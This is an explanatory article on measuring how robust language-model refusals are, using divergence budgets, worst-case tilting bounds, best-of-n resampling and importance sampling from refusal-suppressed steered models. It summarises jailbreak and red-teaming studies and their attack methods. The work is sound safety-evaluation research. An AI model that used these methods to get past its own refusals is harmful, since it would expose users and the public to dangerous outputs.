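# Divergence-Bounded Perturbation as a Test of Refusal Robustness

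## What a divergence budget is and why a red team would use one

A large language model that declines a harmful request still assigns some probability to answering it. Divergence-bounded perturbation tests how firm the refusal is. A tester shifts the model's probabilities over possible responses by a limited amount and then checks whether harmful answers have become common. The divergence budget is the largest departure from the original model that the test allows, measured by a statistical divergence such as the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence.

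Divergence-bounded perturbation is a combination of existing techniques, and no published paper appears to describe it as a complete method. Economists and financial risk managers have worked with divergence limits since the early 2000s, and researchers routinely use divergence penalties when training language models.

### Responses as draws from a distribution

A language model writes a response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. From the prompt and the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

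P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Here x is the prompt and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the response. The probabilities of all possible responses make up the model's output distribution for that prompt. This distribution also depends on how the software picks each token. The same network has a different output distribution if the software always takes the most likely token or discards unlikely tokens before picking.

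A refusal is a response that declines the request. Some developers instead train models to give safe completions, which help as far as safety allows and withhold the harmful part. Red-teaming means attacking a system as an adversary would, to find its failures before real users do. The usual metric is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that draw a harmful response. A judge, either a classifier or another language model, labels each response harmful or not. A prompt's harm probability is the chance that the judge will label one sampled response to it harmful.

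One sampled refusal is weak evidence about that probability, since a model that complies half the time will also refuse on the first try half the time. Even 300 refusals in a row don't rule out a 1% compliance rate, because a model with that rate has about a 5% chance of refusing 300 times in a row. A service with millions of users will sample from the distribution far more often than any tester did.

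The judge is another source of uncertainty. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that many judges count any response that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even when its content is harmless. If a model refuses 90% of the time, helps partly and harmlessly 9% of the time and complies 1% of the time, such a judge puts the probability of harm at 10% when it is 1%.

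### Five ways to measure the change

A divergence is a number that says how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Write P for the original model's output distribution and Q for the altered one, with sums running over all responses y. Five measures come up repeatedly:

- KL divergence, KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y) ln[Q(y)/P(y)]. This is the average, over responses drawn from Q, of the log of Q's probability divided by P's. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat.
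- Reversed KL divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln[P(y)/Q(y)]. The two distributions change places, so the average runs over responses drawn from the original model.
- Total variation, ½ Σ |Q(y) − P(y)|. This is the most by which the probability of any event can differ between the two distributions.
- Chi-squared divergence, Σ (Q(y) − P(y))² / P(y). It squares each change and gives more weight to responses that were rare under P.
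- Maximum divergence, ln max[Q(y)/P(y)]. This is the log of the largest factor by which any response has become more likely.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose a model has only three possible responses to a request. The table shows its original distribution over them and two altered versions.

| | Original P | Altered Q₁ | Altered Q₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Partly help | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
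| Comply | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| KL(Q‖P), nats | 0 | 0.214 | 0.163 |
| KL(P‖Q), nats | 0 | 0.131 | 0.121 |
| Total variation | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Chi-squared | 0 | 0.989 | 0.489 |
| Maximum divergence | 0 | 2.303 | 1.170 |

Both alterations lower the probability of refusal by 20 points, so they have the same total variation distance from the original distribution. But compliance is ten times as likely under Q₁ and no more likely than before under Q₂. The other measures put Q₁ further from the original than Q₂, though the difference in KL divergence is modest. Divergence measures the size of a change but not its direction, so the test needs a judge as well as a divergence budget.

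The order of the two distributions matters for rare answers. In KL(Q₁‖P), the rise in compliance from 1% to 10% contributes 0.230 nats, which is more than the total because the fall in refusals contributes a negative term. In KL(P‖Q₁), the same rise contributes −0.023 nats. A tester who cares about answers that the original model seldom gives will therefore usually want KL(Q‖P). If an altered model never refuses and splits its responses 90 to 10 between partial help and compliance, KL(Q‖P) is 2.30 nats and KL(P‖Q) is infinite.

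A KL figure is close to meaningless unless it is labeled as sequence-level or per-token. Sequence-level divergence compares distributions over whole responses, while per-token divergence compares distributions over the next token at one position. Sequence-level KL is the sum of the expected per-token KLs, with the earlier tokens drawn from Q. Even an average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 3 nats over a 300-token response, which is more than enough to turn the toy model above into one that never refuses.

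### Why the change needs a limit

A tester who can change a model's output distribution without limit can put all the probability on any text they choose, so the result reveals nothing about the original model. Prompts have a milder form of the same problem. Rando and colleagues give the example of a prompt that contains a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. The model outputs harmful text, but the tester has found no new weakness.

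Researchers studying image classifiers agreed early on to limit the attacker to a small change in each pixel, commonly 8/255 of the brightness scale. The classifier passes if it keeps its answer. Rando and colleagues consider passing such a test necessary but not sufficient for robustness, but the shared limit let researchers compare defences. For language models, they write, researchers almost always leave the attacker's search unbounded, which has made comparison harder. They recommend that scientific work focus on formal, well-defined sub-problems. They also note the opposing view that the field is messier because it is finally studying real security problems instead of toy ones. A divergence budget defines a formal sub-problem of the kind they recommend, so a test that uses one can give a clear answer, but only to a narrow question.

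Testers of language models also use other budgets. The one most similar to the pixel limit restricts how far the prompt may change. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) defines a neighbourhood around each prompt by Hamming distance (the number of positions at which two texts of equal length differ), Levenshtein distance (the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other) or distance in meaning. Many studies just cap the number of queries.

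Queries can require different amounts of computation, but a query cap counts them all the same. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) keep a cap of ten queries but also count the floating-point operations each attack uses, and plot the share of successful attacks against that count. They ran three kinds of jailbreak (a prompt built to get round safety training) on 200 harmful behaviours. The first fills in ready-made templates, the second has another language model rewrite the prompt after each failure, and the third uses the target model's gradients and scores more than a hundred candidate prompts at every step. Against the final version of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the templates reached a 50% success rate after an average of 25.7 trillion operations per prompt. The rewriting attack needed 72.4 trillion and the gradient search 503.6 trillion,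 about twenty times as many as the templates.

Counting computation also shows differences between models with similar attack success rates. Templates eventually worked on 99% of behaviours against the smallest Qwen2.5 model in the study and 94% against the largest, but the computation needed to reach 50% rose from 8.2 to 22.8 trillion operations. Some of that rise is due to model size, because a model with more parameters needs more operations to process the same text, regardless of how robust its refusals are. Computation is therefore a better measure of the effort an attack takes than of refusal robustness.

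### Limits on prompts and limits on outputs

Pixels, edits, queries and computation all restrict the attacker. None of them restricts how far the target's output distribution moves. Maloyan shows the difference well, because both quantities appear in one metric. The prompt may change only within its neighbourhood. The metric then takes the largest divergence between the model's next-token distributions for the old prompt and the new one, averaged along a fixed reference response. The output divergence is a reading on the dial here, with no limit on it. (Maloyan reads it with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergence of each distribution from their midpoint and never exceeds 1 with base-2 logarithms. KL can be infinite, when one distribution gives zero probability to something the other allows.)

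Researchers have also used KL divergence when training one model to attack another. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write questions for a 280-billion-parameter chatbot, and a classifier to flag offensive replies. Before reinforcement learning, 3.7% of the question-writer's half a million questions drew offensive replies. They then trained the question-writer by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each offensive reply and penalizing the KL divergence between its next-token distribution and the one it had at the start of that training. Without the penalty, the question-writer tends to end up repeating a single high-scoring question.

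With the weakest penalty tested, the chatbot replied offensively over 40% of the time, up from 3.7%. But 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", and most of those were variants of asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible, so the increase came largely from exploiting one weakness repeatedly. With the strongest penalty tested, the questions were about as varied and effective as a set written by paid human adversaries.

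That KL term kept the questions varied and natural, but it did not limit the chatbot, which stayed unchanged throughout. It was also not strictly a budget, because a penalty discourages divergence without forbidding any amount of it, and the resulting divergence is known only after training. The distinction will matter for much of the evidence on refusals, since some experiments cap divergence, some penalise it, and some only measure it after the change is made.

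*ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the target model's own probabilities to measure how natural a prompt is. The method comes from adaptive stress testing, a technique for finding the likely failures of self-driving cars and robots. It rewards the attacking model both for unsafe text and for prompts to which the target assigns high probability. Across four models, it found likely prompts that led to unsafe continuations in 22% to 75.8% of cases. When the attacker was rewarded only for unsafe text, it moved towards improbable prompts. Here too, likelihood is a weighted term in the reward and not a hard limit. The study shows that ordinary-looking conversation can lead to unsafe text, but it doesn't measure how well a refusal holds, because the targets were base models, which continue a text and have no training to refuse.

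A divergence budget in the strict sense limits how much the target's outputs can change. The tester alters the model or the way it samples, and requires that KL(Q‖P), or another divergence, stay below a number fixed in advance. One way to alter the model is activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the network's internal values while it runs. This shifts the model's behaviour, for example towards or away from refusing, without changing its weights or the prompt.

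Red teams can try only a limited number of prompts, and conditions in use will differ from those in the test in ways nobody anticipated (distribution shift). A divergence budget covers every change to the output distribution up to a given size, whatever its cause. It can also distinguish a model that complies with probability one in a thousand from one that complies with probability one in a billion, even if both refuse in every sample a tester draws. And it leaves a safety margin, as structural engineers do when they design a building for several times the expected load.

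A divergence budget may include output distributions that no prompt could produce. A jailbreak of a few words may also shift the model's output distribution far beyond any budget a tester would consider small. A model can therefore do badly on a divergence test but well against known jailbreaks, or the reverse.

### Where divergence balls come from

A divergence ball is the set of all distributions within a given divergence of a reference distribution. In economics the idea grew out of robust control, the design of decisions that still work when the model behind them is somewhat wrong. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed balls defined by relative entropy, another name for KL divergence, in 2001. Their decision-maker has one working model of the economy, doesn't fully trust it, and wants a rule that performs acceptably under every model in the ball around it.

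In *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003) use a statistical test to decide which nearby models a decision-maker should worry about, namely those that cannot be distinguished from the working model with the available data. They calculate how often the best test would pick the wrong model after 200 quarters of observations. In their simplest case, where the alternative adds a constant drift, the test is wrong 24% of the time for a shift of 0.10, 7.9% for 0.20 and 0.2% for 0.40. By their formulas, these shifts correspond to KL divergences of 1, 4 and 16 nats over the whole record. They treat shifts somewhat below 0.20 as hard to detect and a shift of 0.40 as easy.

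The same construction is used in finance to address a problem with stress tests, in which a bank calculates its losses under a bad scenario. Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Systematic stress tests with entropic plausibility constraints*, point out that testers who handpick scenarios may overlook dangerous ones or choose some that are too implausible to take seriously. They propose searching for the worst case among all distributions within a relative entropy ball. Red teams that rely on a handpicked list of jailbreaks can make the same mistakes.

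*Measuring Distribution Model Risk* (Breuer and Csiszár, 2013) gives the general form. It defines the model risk of a portfolio with value X as the largest expected loss under any distribution P for which D(P‖P₀) ≤ k. Here P₀ is a reference distribution estimated from past data, k is a radius, and D may be KL or one of a wide family of divergences. A divergence-bounded test of refusal is based on the same calculation, with the original language model as P₀ and the judge's harmful label as the loss.

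Two of their cautions apply here. First, they know of no axioms that single out KL or any other divergence as the right one for measuring risk, so the choice is partly convention. Second, a KL ball of any radius contains only distributions that give zero probability to whatever P₀ rules out. In principle a language model gives every token some probability, but sampling software that discards unlikely tokens sets their probabilities to zero. A harmful answer that depends on one of those tokens then lies outside every KL budget, however large.

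Breuer and Csiszár say that the user has to choose the size of the ball, k, by hand. In a later version of the paper, Breuer and Csiszár (2013) compare this to choosing the confidence level in Value at Risk, a standard measure of financial risk. The detection rule from robust control is less arbitrary, and a tester could adapt it to language models by asking how many responses an observer would need to notice the change. In the three-outcome example, the shift that raised compliance from 1% to 10% had a divergence of 0.214 nats per response. KL adds up over independent responses, so twenty of them bring the total to about 4.3 nats, roughly the level at which the economists' test was wrong only 8% of the time. For a change to take 2,000 responses to detect that reliably, the budget would have to be about 0.002 nats per response.

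## The worst case a divergence budget allows

In the worst case, an adversary knows which responses the judge will label harmful and makes them as likely as possible. The adversary can replace the model's output distribution P with any distribution Q, provided that KL(Q‖P) stays within a budget of B nats. An exact equation gives the highest harm probability they can reach, which depends only on B and the model's original harm probability.

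### The ideal attack

Call the original harm probability p and the altered one q. Sort all possible responses into harmful and harmless. The probability of a response is then the probability of its group times its share within the group, so the logarithm in the KL formula splits into two parts. Averaging over draws from Q gives

KL(Q‖P) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] + q KL(Q_H‖P_H) + (1 − q) KL(Q_S‖P_S)

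Here Q_H and P_H are the distributions over harmful responses alone, and Q_S and P_S are those over harmless ones. The last two terms measure changes within each group. They use up budget without raising q, and they are never negative, so the best the adversary can do is make them zero by keeping the relative probabilities inside each group as they were. The whole budget then goes on moving probability from one group to the other, and the largest reachable q solves

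q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] = B

The left side is zero at q = p and increases continuously to −ln p at q = 1. The equation therefore has exactly one solution above p for any budget below −ln p, and a budget of −ln p or more lets the adversary make harm certain.

The distribution that reaches this maximum is a tilted version of P. It is formed by multiplying the probability of every harmful response by the same factor and then rescaling all the probabilities so that they sum to one.

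If a model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 responses (p = 0.0001), a budget of 0.1 nats lets the adversary raise that rate to about 2.3%, and a budget of 1 nat to about 15.5%. Raising it to 100% takes 9.21 nats. The table gives the corresponding figures for other starting probabilities.

| Original harm probability p | Largest q at 0.1 nats | Largest q at 1 nat | Cost of certain harm, nats |
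|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 0.357 | 4.61 |
| 0.0001 | 0.023 | 0.155 | 9.21 |
| 0.000001 | 0.012 | 0.095 | 13.82 |
| 0.000000001 | 0.0068 | 0.059 | 20.72 |

Making harmful answers rarer does little to lower the worst case. Between the second row and the last, p falls by a factor of 100,000, but the worst case at 1 nat falls only from 15.5% to 5.9%. When p is small, raising the probability of harm to q requires a divergence of very roughly q ln(1/p), which grows only logarithmically as p shrinks.

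Even a budget of 0.002 nats per response, a change that would take about 2,000 responses to detect, lets the adversary raise the harm probability from one in 10,000 to about one in 800.

The divergence needed to make an outcome certain also appears in work on making models safer. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) train reasoning models on their own responses after a safety classifier has removed the harmful ones. Their Lemma 4.1 states that, for any distribution r containing only accepted responses, KL(r‖P) equals −ln α plus the divergence of r from the filtered version of P, where α is the chance that the classifier accepts a response drawn from P. The smallest possible KL(r‖P) is therefore −ln α, reached when r is the filtered model itself. The proof works for any yes-or-no label, so the smallest divergence for a distribution containing only harmful responses is −ln p.

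The divergence needed can be very different in the two directions. Before this training, the smallest Qwen3 model that Lee and colleagues tested gave harmful responses to 68.4% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard test set. For a single prompt with that harm probability, making every response safe would require a divergence of about 1.15 nats, and making every response harmful would require 0.38.

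### Pinsker's looser bound

Pinsker's inequality, which relates KL divergence to total variation, implies that |q − p| is at most √(B/2). For the model with p = 0.0001, this bound allows a rise of 22 percentage points at 0.1 nats and 71 points at 1 nat, whereas the exact worst-case values of q are 2.3% and 15.5%. At 2 nats and above, the bound is at least 100 points, so it rules out no value of q.

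Pinsker's inequality is loose here because its bound on the increase in harm probability does not depend on p. It is nearly exact for a model that complies half the time, where 0.1 nats can raise the harm probability to 72.0% and Pinsker gives 72.4%. In a refusal test, harmful answers are rare, and each additional percentage point of harm probability uses more of the divergence budget.

A tester can use Pinsker's bound without knowing p, but the exact calculation needs only a ceiling on p, because the worst case gets worse as p rises. After 300 straight refusals, the tester can set that ceiling at 1% with about 95% confidence. A budget of 0.1 nats then allows at most 8.1% by the exact calculation, compared with 23% by Pinsker's bound.

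### Why the choice of divergence changes the verdict

The same argument works for the other measures. For each of them, the best attack leaves the proportions within the harmful and harmless groups alone, so the calculation again needs only p and q. With a budget of 1, the limits are:

| Measure limited to 1 | Equation for the largest q | q if p = 0.0001 | q if p = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum divergence | q = 2.718p | 0.00027 | 0.0000027 |
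| Chi-squared | (q − p)² = p(1 − p) | 0.010 | 0.0010 |
| KL(Q‖P) | as above, with B = 1 | 0.155 | 0.095 |
| KL(P‖Q) | p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] = 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

A model with p = 0.0001 therefore passes easily or fails badly depending on which measure the tester picked. Part of the disagreement arises because the measures use different scales. Raising the harm probability from 0.01% to 1% corresponds to a maximum divergence of 4.6, a chi-squared divergence of 0.98, a KL(Q‖P) of 0.036 and a KL(P‖Q) of 0.0095. If the tester used these values as the budgets, all four tests would allow a maximum harm probability of exactly 1% for this prompt.

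The same four budgets would still allow different worst cases on the next prompt. If its harm probability p is one in a million, the worst case is 0.01% under maximum divergence, 0.10% under chi-squared, 0.48% under KL(Q‖P) and 0.95% under KL(P‖Q). The measures differ in how much the worst case shrinks as harmful answers become rarer. It shrinks in proportion to p under maximum divergence, in proportion to the square root of p under chi-squared, and only logarithmically under KL(Q‖P). Under KL(P‖Q) it hardly shrinks at all.

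KL(P‖Q) behaves this way because it averages over responses drawn from the original model, which are almost never harmful. The adversary uses up its budget only by making ordinary answers less common. Lee and colleagues derive the limiting case, in which the target distribution contains only safe responses, while studying how well a fine-tuned model matches its safe training data. If the fine-tuned model is δ nats from the target in this direction, its chance of giving an unsafe response is at most 1 − e^(−δ), which is 63% at 1 nat and 9.5% at 0.1 nats.

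The choice of divergence depends on the purpose of the test. Maximum divergence suits a test against an adversary who can multiply the probability of any response by at most a fixed factor. KL(Q‖P) suits a tester who cares about how much evidence of a change each response gives an observer on average. A report that a refusal "survived a divergence of 1" can't be interpreted unless it names the divergence.

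### Budgets per token, per response and per prompt

All of these figures are for whole responses, while many experiments measure divergence per token. Because token probabilities multiply, their logarithms add, which gives the chain rule for KL:

KL(Q‖P) = Σₜ E_Q[ KL( Q(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ) ]

Here E_Q averages over earlier tokens drawn from Q. At 0.02 nats per token, a 500-token response uses 10 nats, which is more than the 9.21 nats needed to make harm certain when p = 0.0001.

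A cap of 0.02 nats on every token is still stricter than a total of 10 nats, because the adversary can't concentrate all 10 nats on a few tokens. How much stricter depends on where the response can turn harmful. If the first token alone determines whether the response is harmful, the adversary can use only 0.02 nats, which raises the harm probability from 0.01% to about 0.6%. If instead the response could turn harmful at any of its 500 tokens, with an equal chance at each and a total of 0.01% before perturbation, the adversary can use 0.02 nats at every token and raise the probability to about 70%. A tester therefore needs to know where in a response the model's refusals can fail before calculating a worst case from a per-token limit.

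A divergence averaged over prompts can also hide a large change on a single prompt. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) defines KL divergence both for a single prompt and as an average over a distribution of prompts. The average is the natural figure to report for a whole model. But an average of 0.1 nats over 100 prompts allows 10 nats in total, enough for an adversary to make the model comply every time on one prompt while leaving the other 99 unchanged. Spreading the budget evenly would produce more harmful answers overall, about 2.3 per 100 responses instead of 1, but concentrating it is far better for someone who wants the answer to one particular request. A guarantee about individual prompts therefore requires a separate divergence budget for each prompt.

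### Reading a budget as a number of tries

Nats are hard to picture, but best-of-n sampling offers a way to translate them into something like a number of attempts. Developers use it to improve a model's answers by drawing n responses, scoring them with a reward function and keeping the best. Someone who scores the responses by harmfulness instead can use the same procedure to find the most harmful one.

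Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between the best-of-n distribution and the original is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, a formula that papers had for years given as the exact value. Their counterexample to equality is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. With ten draws, the formula gives 1.40 nats, but the true divergence is 0.69. The formula grows without limit as n increases, while the true value never exceeds ln 2, because selection can at most return the better output every time.

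They also show that the formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ if the reward ranks all responses without ties and no single response has a probability above δ. The formula is therefore accurate when n²δ is much smaller than 1, which roughly means that the n draws are unlikely to include the same text twice. Refusals can easily break this condition. If a model gives the same stock refusal a third of the time, the error bound is already larger than the formula's value at n = 2.

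Ties can also make the formula far overstate the true divergence. A judge that labels responses only "harmful" or "harmless" can't rank one harmful response above another. Suppose an adversary draws n responses and returns a harmful one if there is one, choosing at random among ties. The harm probability rises to 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, while the proportions within each group stay the same, exactly as in the ideal tilt. The true divergence is then the two-group expression from the start of this section.

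For p = 0.0001, a budget of 0.1 nats corresponds to about 228 tries and a budget of 1 nat to about 1,690. The formula gives 6.4 nats for 1,690 tries. The figures differ because an adversary with a fine-grained score would use extra divergence to pick the most harmful of the harmful answers, while an adversary with a yes-or-no judge doesn't.

Converting a budget into tries with the general formula gives a much smaller number, about six tries for 1 nat. The conversion is safe in the sense that picking the best of six stays within 1 nat whatever the scoring rule. But at p = 0.0001, six tries produce a harmful answer only 0.06% of the time, and a tester who took that for the worst case at 1 nat would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 260.

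The conversion is simplest for maximum divergence, which is at most ln n because drawing n responses and keeping one can't make any response more than n times as likely. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives bounds on best-of-n for a family of measures that includes KL and maximum divergence. It also bounds the reversed divergence, KL(P‖Q), by n − 1 − ln n. For 100 draws, the limits are 3.6 nats in KL(Q‖P), 4.6 in maximum divergence and 94 in KL(P‖Q). The last limit is so large because picking the best of 100 makes the lowest-scoring responses extremely unlikely, and KL(P‖Q) is very sensitive to such reductions.

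### An adversary who can move the output a fixed distance

Real attackers mostly work through prompts. In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) ask what happens if rewording a prompt can move the output distribution only a limited distance. They divide each prompt into a concept, such as instructions for making something dangerous, and a query, which is the wording around it. The adversary may change the query but not the concept.

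For a given harmful concept, they treat every possible output distribution as a point in a geometric space. The points where harmful responses have a total probability of at least a threshold τ make up the harmful zone, and the rest make up the safety zone. A low threshold is realistic because an attacker may need only one useful answer. With τ at 1%, a model on the edge of the harmful zone produces a harmful answer about once every 100 calls.

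An ε-bounded adversary can find queries that move the output distribution by up to ε towards the harmful zone. The proof measures this distance as the sum of the absolute changes in probability. Any probability gained by harmful responses must come from harmless ones, so a move of ε adds at most ε/2 to the harm probability. The adversary therefore succeeds if the model's harm probability is already at least τ − ε/2.

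Su and colleagues prove a lower bound on the chance that a safety-trained model is within reach of such an adversary. If every output distribution over the available responses were equally likely, and a sizeable share of those responses were harmful, almost all of the space of distributions would lie in the harmful zone. Suppose 300 of 1,000 possible responses are harmful. A distribution picked at random gives the harmful ones about 30% of the probability, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the harmful zone starts at 1%, that threshold is about 20 standard deviations below the average, so the safe region is tiny. They conclude that jailbreaking cannot be prevented under reasonable assumptions.

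The theorem assumes that safety training leaves harmful responses possible. This is plausible for the training Su and colleagues discuss, which rewards good responses and penalises divergence from the starting model. Beirami and colleagues note that the ideal result of such training is another tilted distribution, in which every probability has been multiplied by a positive factor. Tilting can make a harmful response extremely rare but can't bring its probability to zero. Su and colleagues also cite experiments that drew varied harmful answers from safety-trained models just by changing how the software sampled tokens.

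The assumption that a model doesn't give the same response to everything is harder to accept for refusals, which can be very repetitive. The division into concept and query is also an idealisation, because rewording a request can change what counts as a correct answer.

A more serious weakness of the volume argument is that trained models aren't spread evenly over the space. Safety training is meant to concentrate them in the small safe region. The theorem allows for this with a correction factor, which is the largest ratio of the density of trained models to that of an even spread, taken over the part of the safety zone that the adversary can't reach. This factor grows as training improves. If 99% of trained models end up out of reach, the corrected lower bound on the adversary's success is at most 1%. The theorem therefore shows that safety training has to work against the geometry, which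 doesn't mean it must fail.

The distance in the proof is also twice the total variation, so raising p by a given amount takes the same distance however small p is. With a threshold of 1%, an ε of 0.02 is enough to move any model into the harmful zone, including one that never complies. The theorem assumes that prompts can move real models that far, but this is an empirical question.

### Comparing two ideal attackers

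*LIAR* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different measure of how much protection safety training provides, called the safety net. It compares two ideal attackers, one starting from the model before safety training and the other from the safety-trained model. Each trains its model to maximise an unsafe reward, with a penalty for KL divergence from its starting model. The safety net is the difference between the average unsafe rewards they achieve. A large difference means safety training has made the second attacker's job much harder.

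The measure is easy to interpret when the unsafe reward is the safe reward with its sign reversed and the attackers face the same penalty rate as the developers did. Safety training multiplied each response's probability by a factor, and the second attacker's tilt divides it by the same factor, which returns the model to its state before the training. The first attacker ends up equally far past that state in the harmful direction. With the same amount of tilting as the developers used, the second attacker can therefore undo the safety training but do no worse.

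Beetham and colleagues prove that the safety net is no larger than the range of the unsafe reward minus the safe reward. They estimate this upper bound very roughly. For each harmful request, they vary the prompt ten times, measure how unlikely the model is to begin with an agreeable word, and subtract the lowest value from the highest. The scores run from 211 for Falcon-7b, one of the easiest models to attack, to 253 for Llama2-7b, the hardest. They describe the scores as inversely aligned with attack success. But Pythia scores 247.5, slightly above Vicuna-7b at 245.6, even though a single attempt succeeded 76% of the time against Pythia and 13% against Vicuna. The definition is useful for thinking about penalised attackers, but these scores are weak evidence about any particular model.

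### Does it matter if nobody can reach the bound?

Most real adversaries have far less freedom than the worst case assumes. The ideal tilt requires knowing, before the model writes anything, which complete responses the judge will label harmful, and raising the probability of each by the same factor. Someone who writes prompts can choose only among the distributions that prompts produce. Someone who steers the network's internal values is also limited. *Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention* (2026) proves that, if the network is smooth enough, the output divergence is at most a constant times the square of the change in its hidden state. The 15.5% in the example is therefore not a forecast of what attackers will achieve with 1 nat.

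An upper bound is useful even if no attack can reach it. If the ideal adversary can't get past 1% within a budget, neither can a steering vector, a reworded prompt or a method nobody has invented yet, as long as it stays within the same budget. A person who keeps sampling and uses a yes-or-no judge to pick out a harmful answer does reach the bound exactly.

The calculation can also be run in reverse, to find the smallest divergence that could produce a given rise in harm probability. If a jailbreak raises the harm probability for a request from 0.01% to 50%, it must have moved the output distribution by at least 3.9 nats, whatever the prompt did inside the network. Testers can use this to check whether the budgets they are considering are close to the size of real attacks.

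A low worst case is reassuring, but a high one may mean only that the ideal adversary is too strong. With a large budget, every model fails. To keep the worst case below 1% at a budget of 0.01 nats, the original harm probability would have to be below about 0.16%, which a tester could check with a couple of thousand responses. At 0.1 nats, it would have to be below about one in six million, and confirming that by ordinary sampling would take roughly 18 million responses to a single prompt, none of them harmful. At 1 nat, it would have to be around 10⁻⁴⁶, which no test could confirm.

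## Estimating rare harmful answers by sampling from an unsafe version

The worst-case calculation starts from the probability p that the original model gives a harmful answer, but ordinary sampling estimates small values of p poorly. A tester who draws 10,000 responses from a model with p = 0.0001 has a 37% chance of seeing no harmful answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, instead estimate p by building an unsafe version of the model, sampling from it, and correcting for the difference between the two models.

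### Importance sampling in a small example

Importance sampling estimates p, the original model's probability of giving a harmful response, using responses drawn from a proposal model. A judge labels each response as harmful or harmless. A harmful response scores its importance weight, which is the original model's probability of that response divided by the proposal's, and a harmless response scores zero. The estimate is the average score over all draws. Its expected value is p if the proposal can produce every harmful response the original can.

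Suppose a model almost always refuses a certain request and has only two harmful answers to it, a short one and a long one.

| | Original model | Good proposal | Poor proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of refusal | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of short harmful answer | 0.00008 | 0.4 | 0.001 |
| Probability of long harmful answer | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 0.499 |
| Weight of a refusal | | 2.0 | 2.0 |
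| Weight of the short answer | | 0.0002 | 0.08 |
| Weight of the long answer | | 0.0002 | 0.00004 |

With the good proposal, half the draws are harmful and each harmful draw has a weight of 0.0002, so the estimate is about 0.0001. With a hundred draws, the standard error is about 10% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need a million draws for the same precision.

The poor proposal gives harmful answers just as often, but nearly always the long one. The short answer makes up 80% of the real harm probability, yet this proposal produces it only once in 1,000 draws. In about nine out of ten runs of 100 draws, the short answer never appears and the estimate is near 0.00002, a fifth of the true value. In most of the other runs, it appears once and raises the estimate to about 0.0008, eight times the true value. The average over all runs is still correct because the overestimates offset the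 underestimates.

### Building the unsafe version

Angell and colleagues create their proposals by activation steering. For refusals, they partly suppress an internal direction associated with refusing. Stronger steering makes harmful answers more frequent but less like the harmful answers the original model would give, which is the same problem the poor proposal above has.

Two adjustments keep the proposal closer to the original model. The first averages the steered and original models' next-token probabilities at each step, so any response the original could produce has some probability under the proposal. The second uses the steered model only for the opening tokens and the original for the rest. After the switch, the proposal and the original assign the same probabilities, so the later tokens cancel out of the importance weight. If the two models were averaged equally for the first ten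 tokens and the original generated the rest, no response could have a weight above 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

The ideal proposal is the original model restricted to its harmful answers. Every draw from it is harmful and has a weight of exactly p, the probability being estimated, so a single draw would be enough to find p. Of all the distributions that make harm certain, this one also has the smallest KL divergence from the original model, −ln p nats. Nobody can sample from it without a lot of compute, because that requires finding the original model's rare harmful answers, which is the problem the proposal was meant to solve.

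To find the best available substitute, Angell and colleagues use the cross-entropy method. Write q* for the ideal proposal and q for a candidate. The KL divergence from one to the other is

KL(q*‖q) = E_q*[ln q*(y)] − E_q*[ln q(y)]

The first term is the same for every candidate, so the closest candidate is the one that gives the highest average log-probability to responses drawn from q*. To approximate that average, the method draws responses from a random assortment of steered models, keeps the harmful ones, and weights each by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the assortment. It can then score every candidate on this one set of responses.

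They tuned a single proposal on 10% of the queries and used it for all of them. With 500 samples per query, it had a lower mean squared error on every model than the fixed steering strengths they compared it with.

### Divergence as a sampling cost

An accurate estimate needs roughly e^KL samples, where KL is the KL divergence from the ideal proposal to the one in use. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) takes this rule from a 2018 theorem by Chatterjee and Diaconis. With fewer samples, the estimate will probably be too low.

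In the small example, the good proposal is 0.69 nats from the ideal, so it needs about 2 draws. The poor proposal is 5.2 nats away and needs about 175. A tester can also use the original model as the proposal. It is 9.2 nats from the ideal, so it needs 10,000 draws, which is the 1/p expected from ordinary sampling.

Estimates are useless with fewer draws than this, and precise estimates require many more. Xun and colleagues show that the variance depends on a chi-squared divergence, which can be enormous even when the KL is moderate. A standard error of 10% requires 100 draws from the good proposal and about 64,000 from the poor one. The proposal with the smallest KL therefore may not have the smallest variance.

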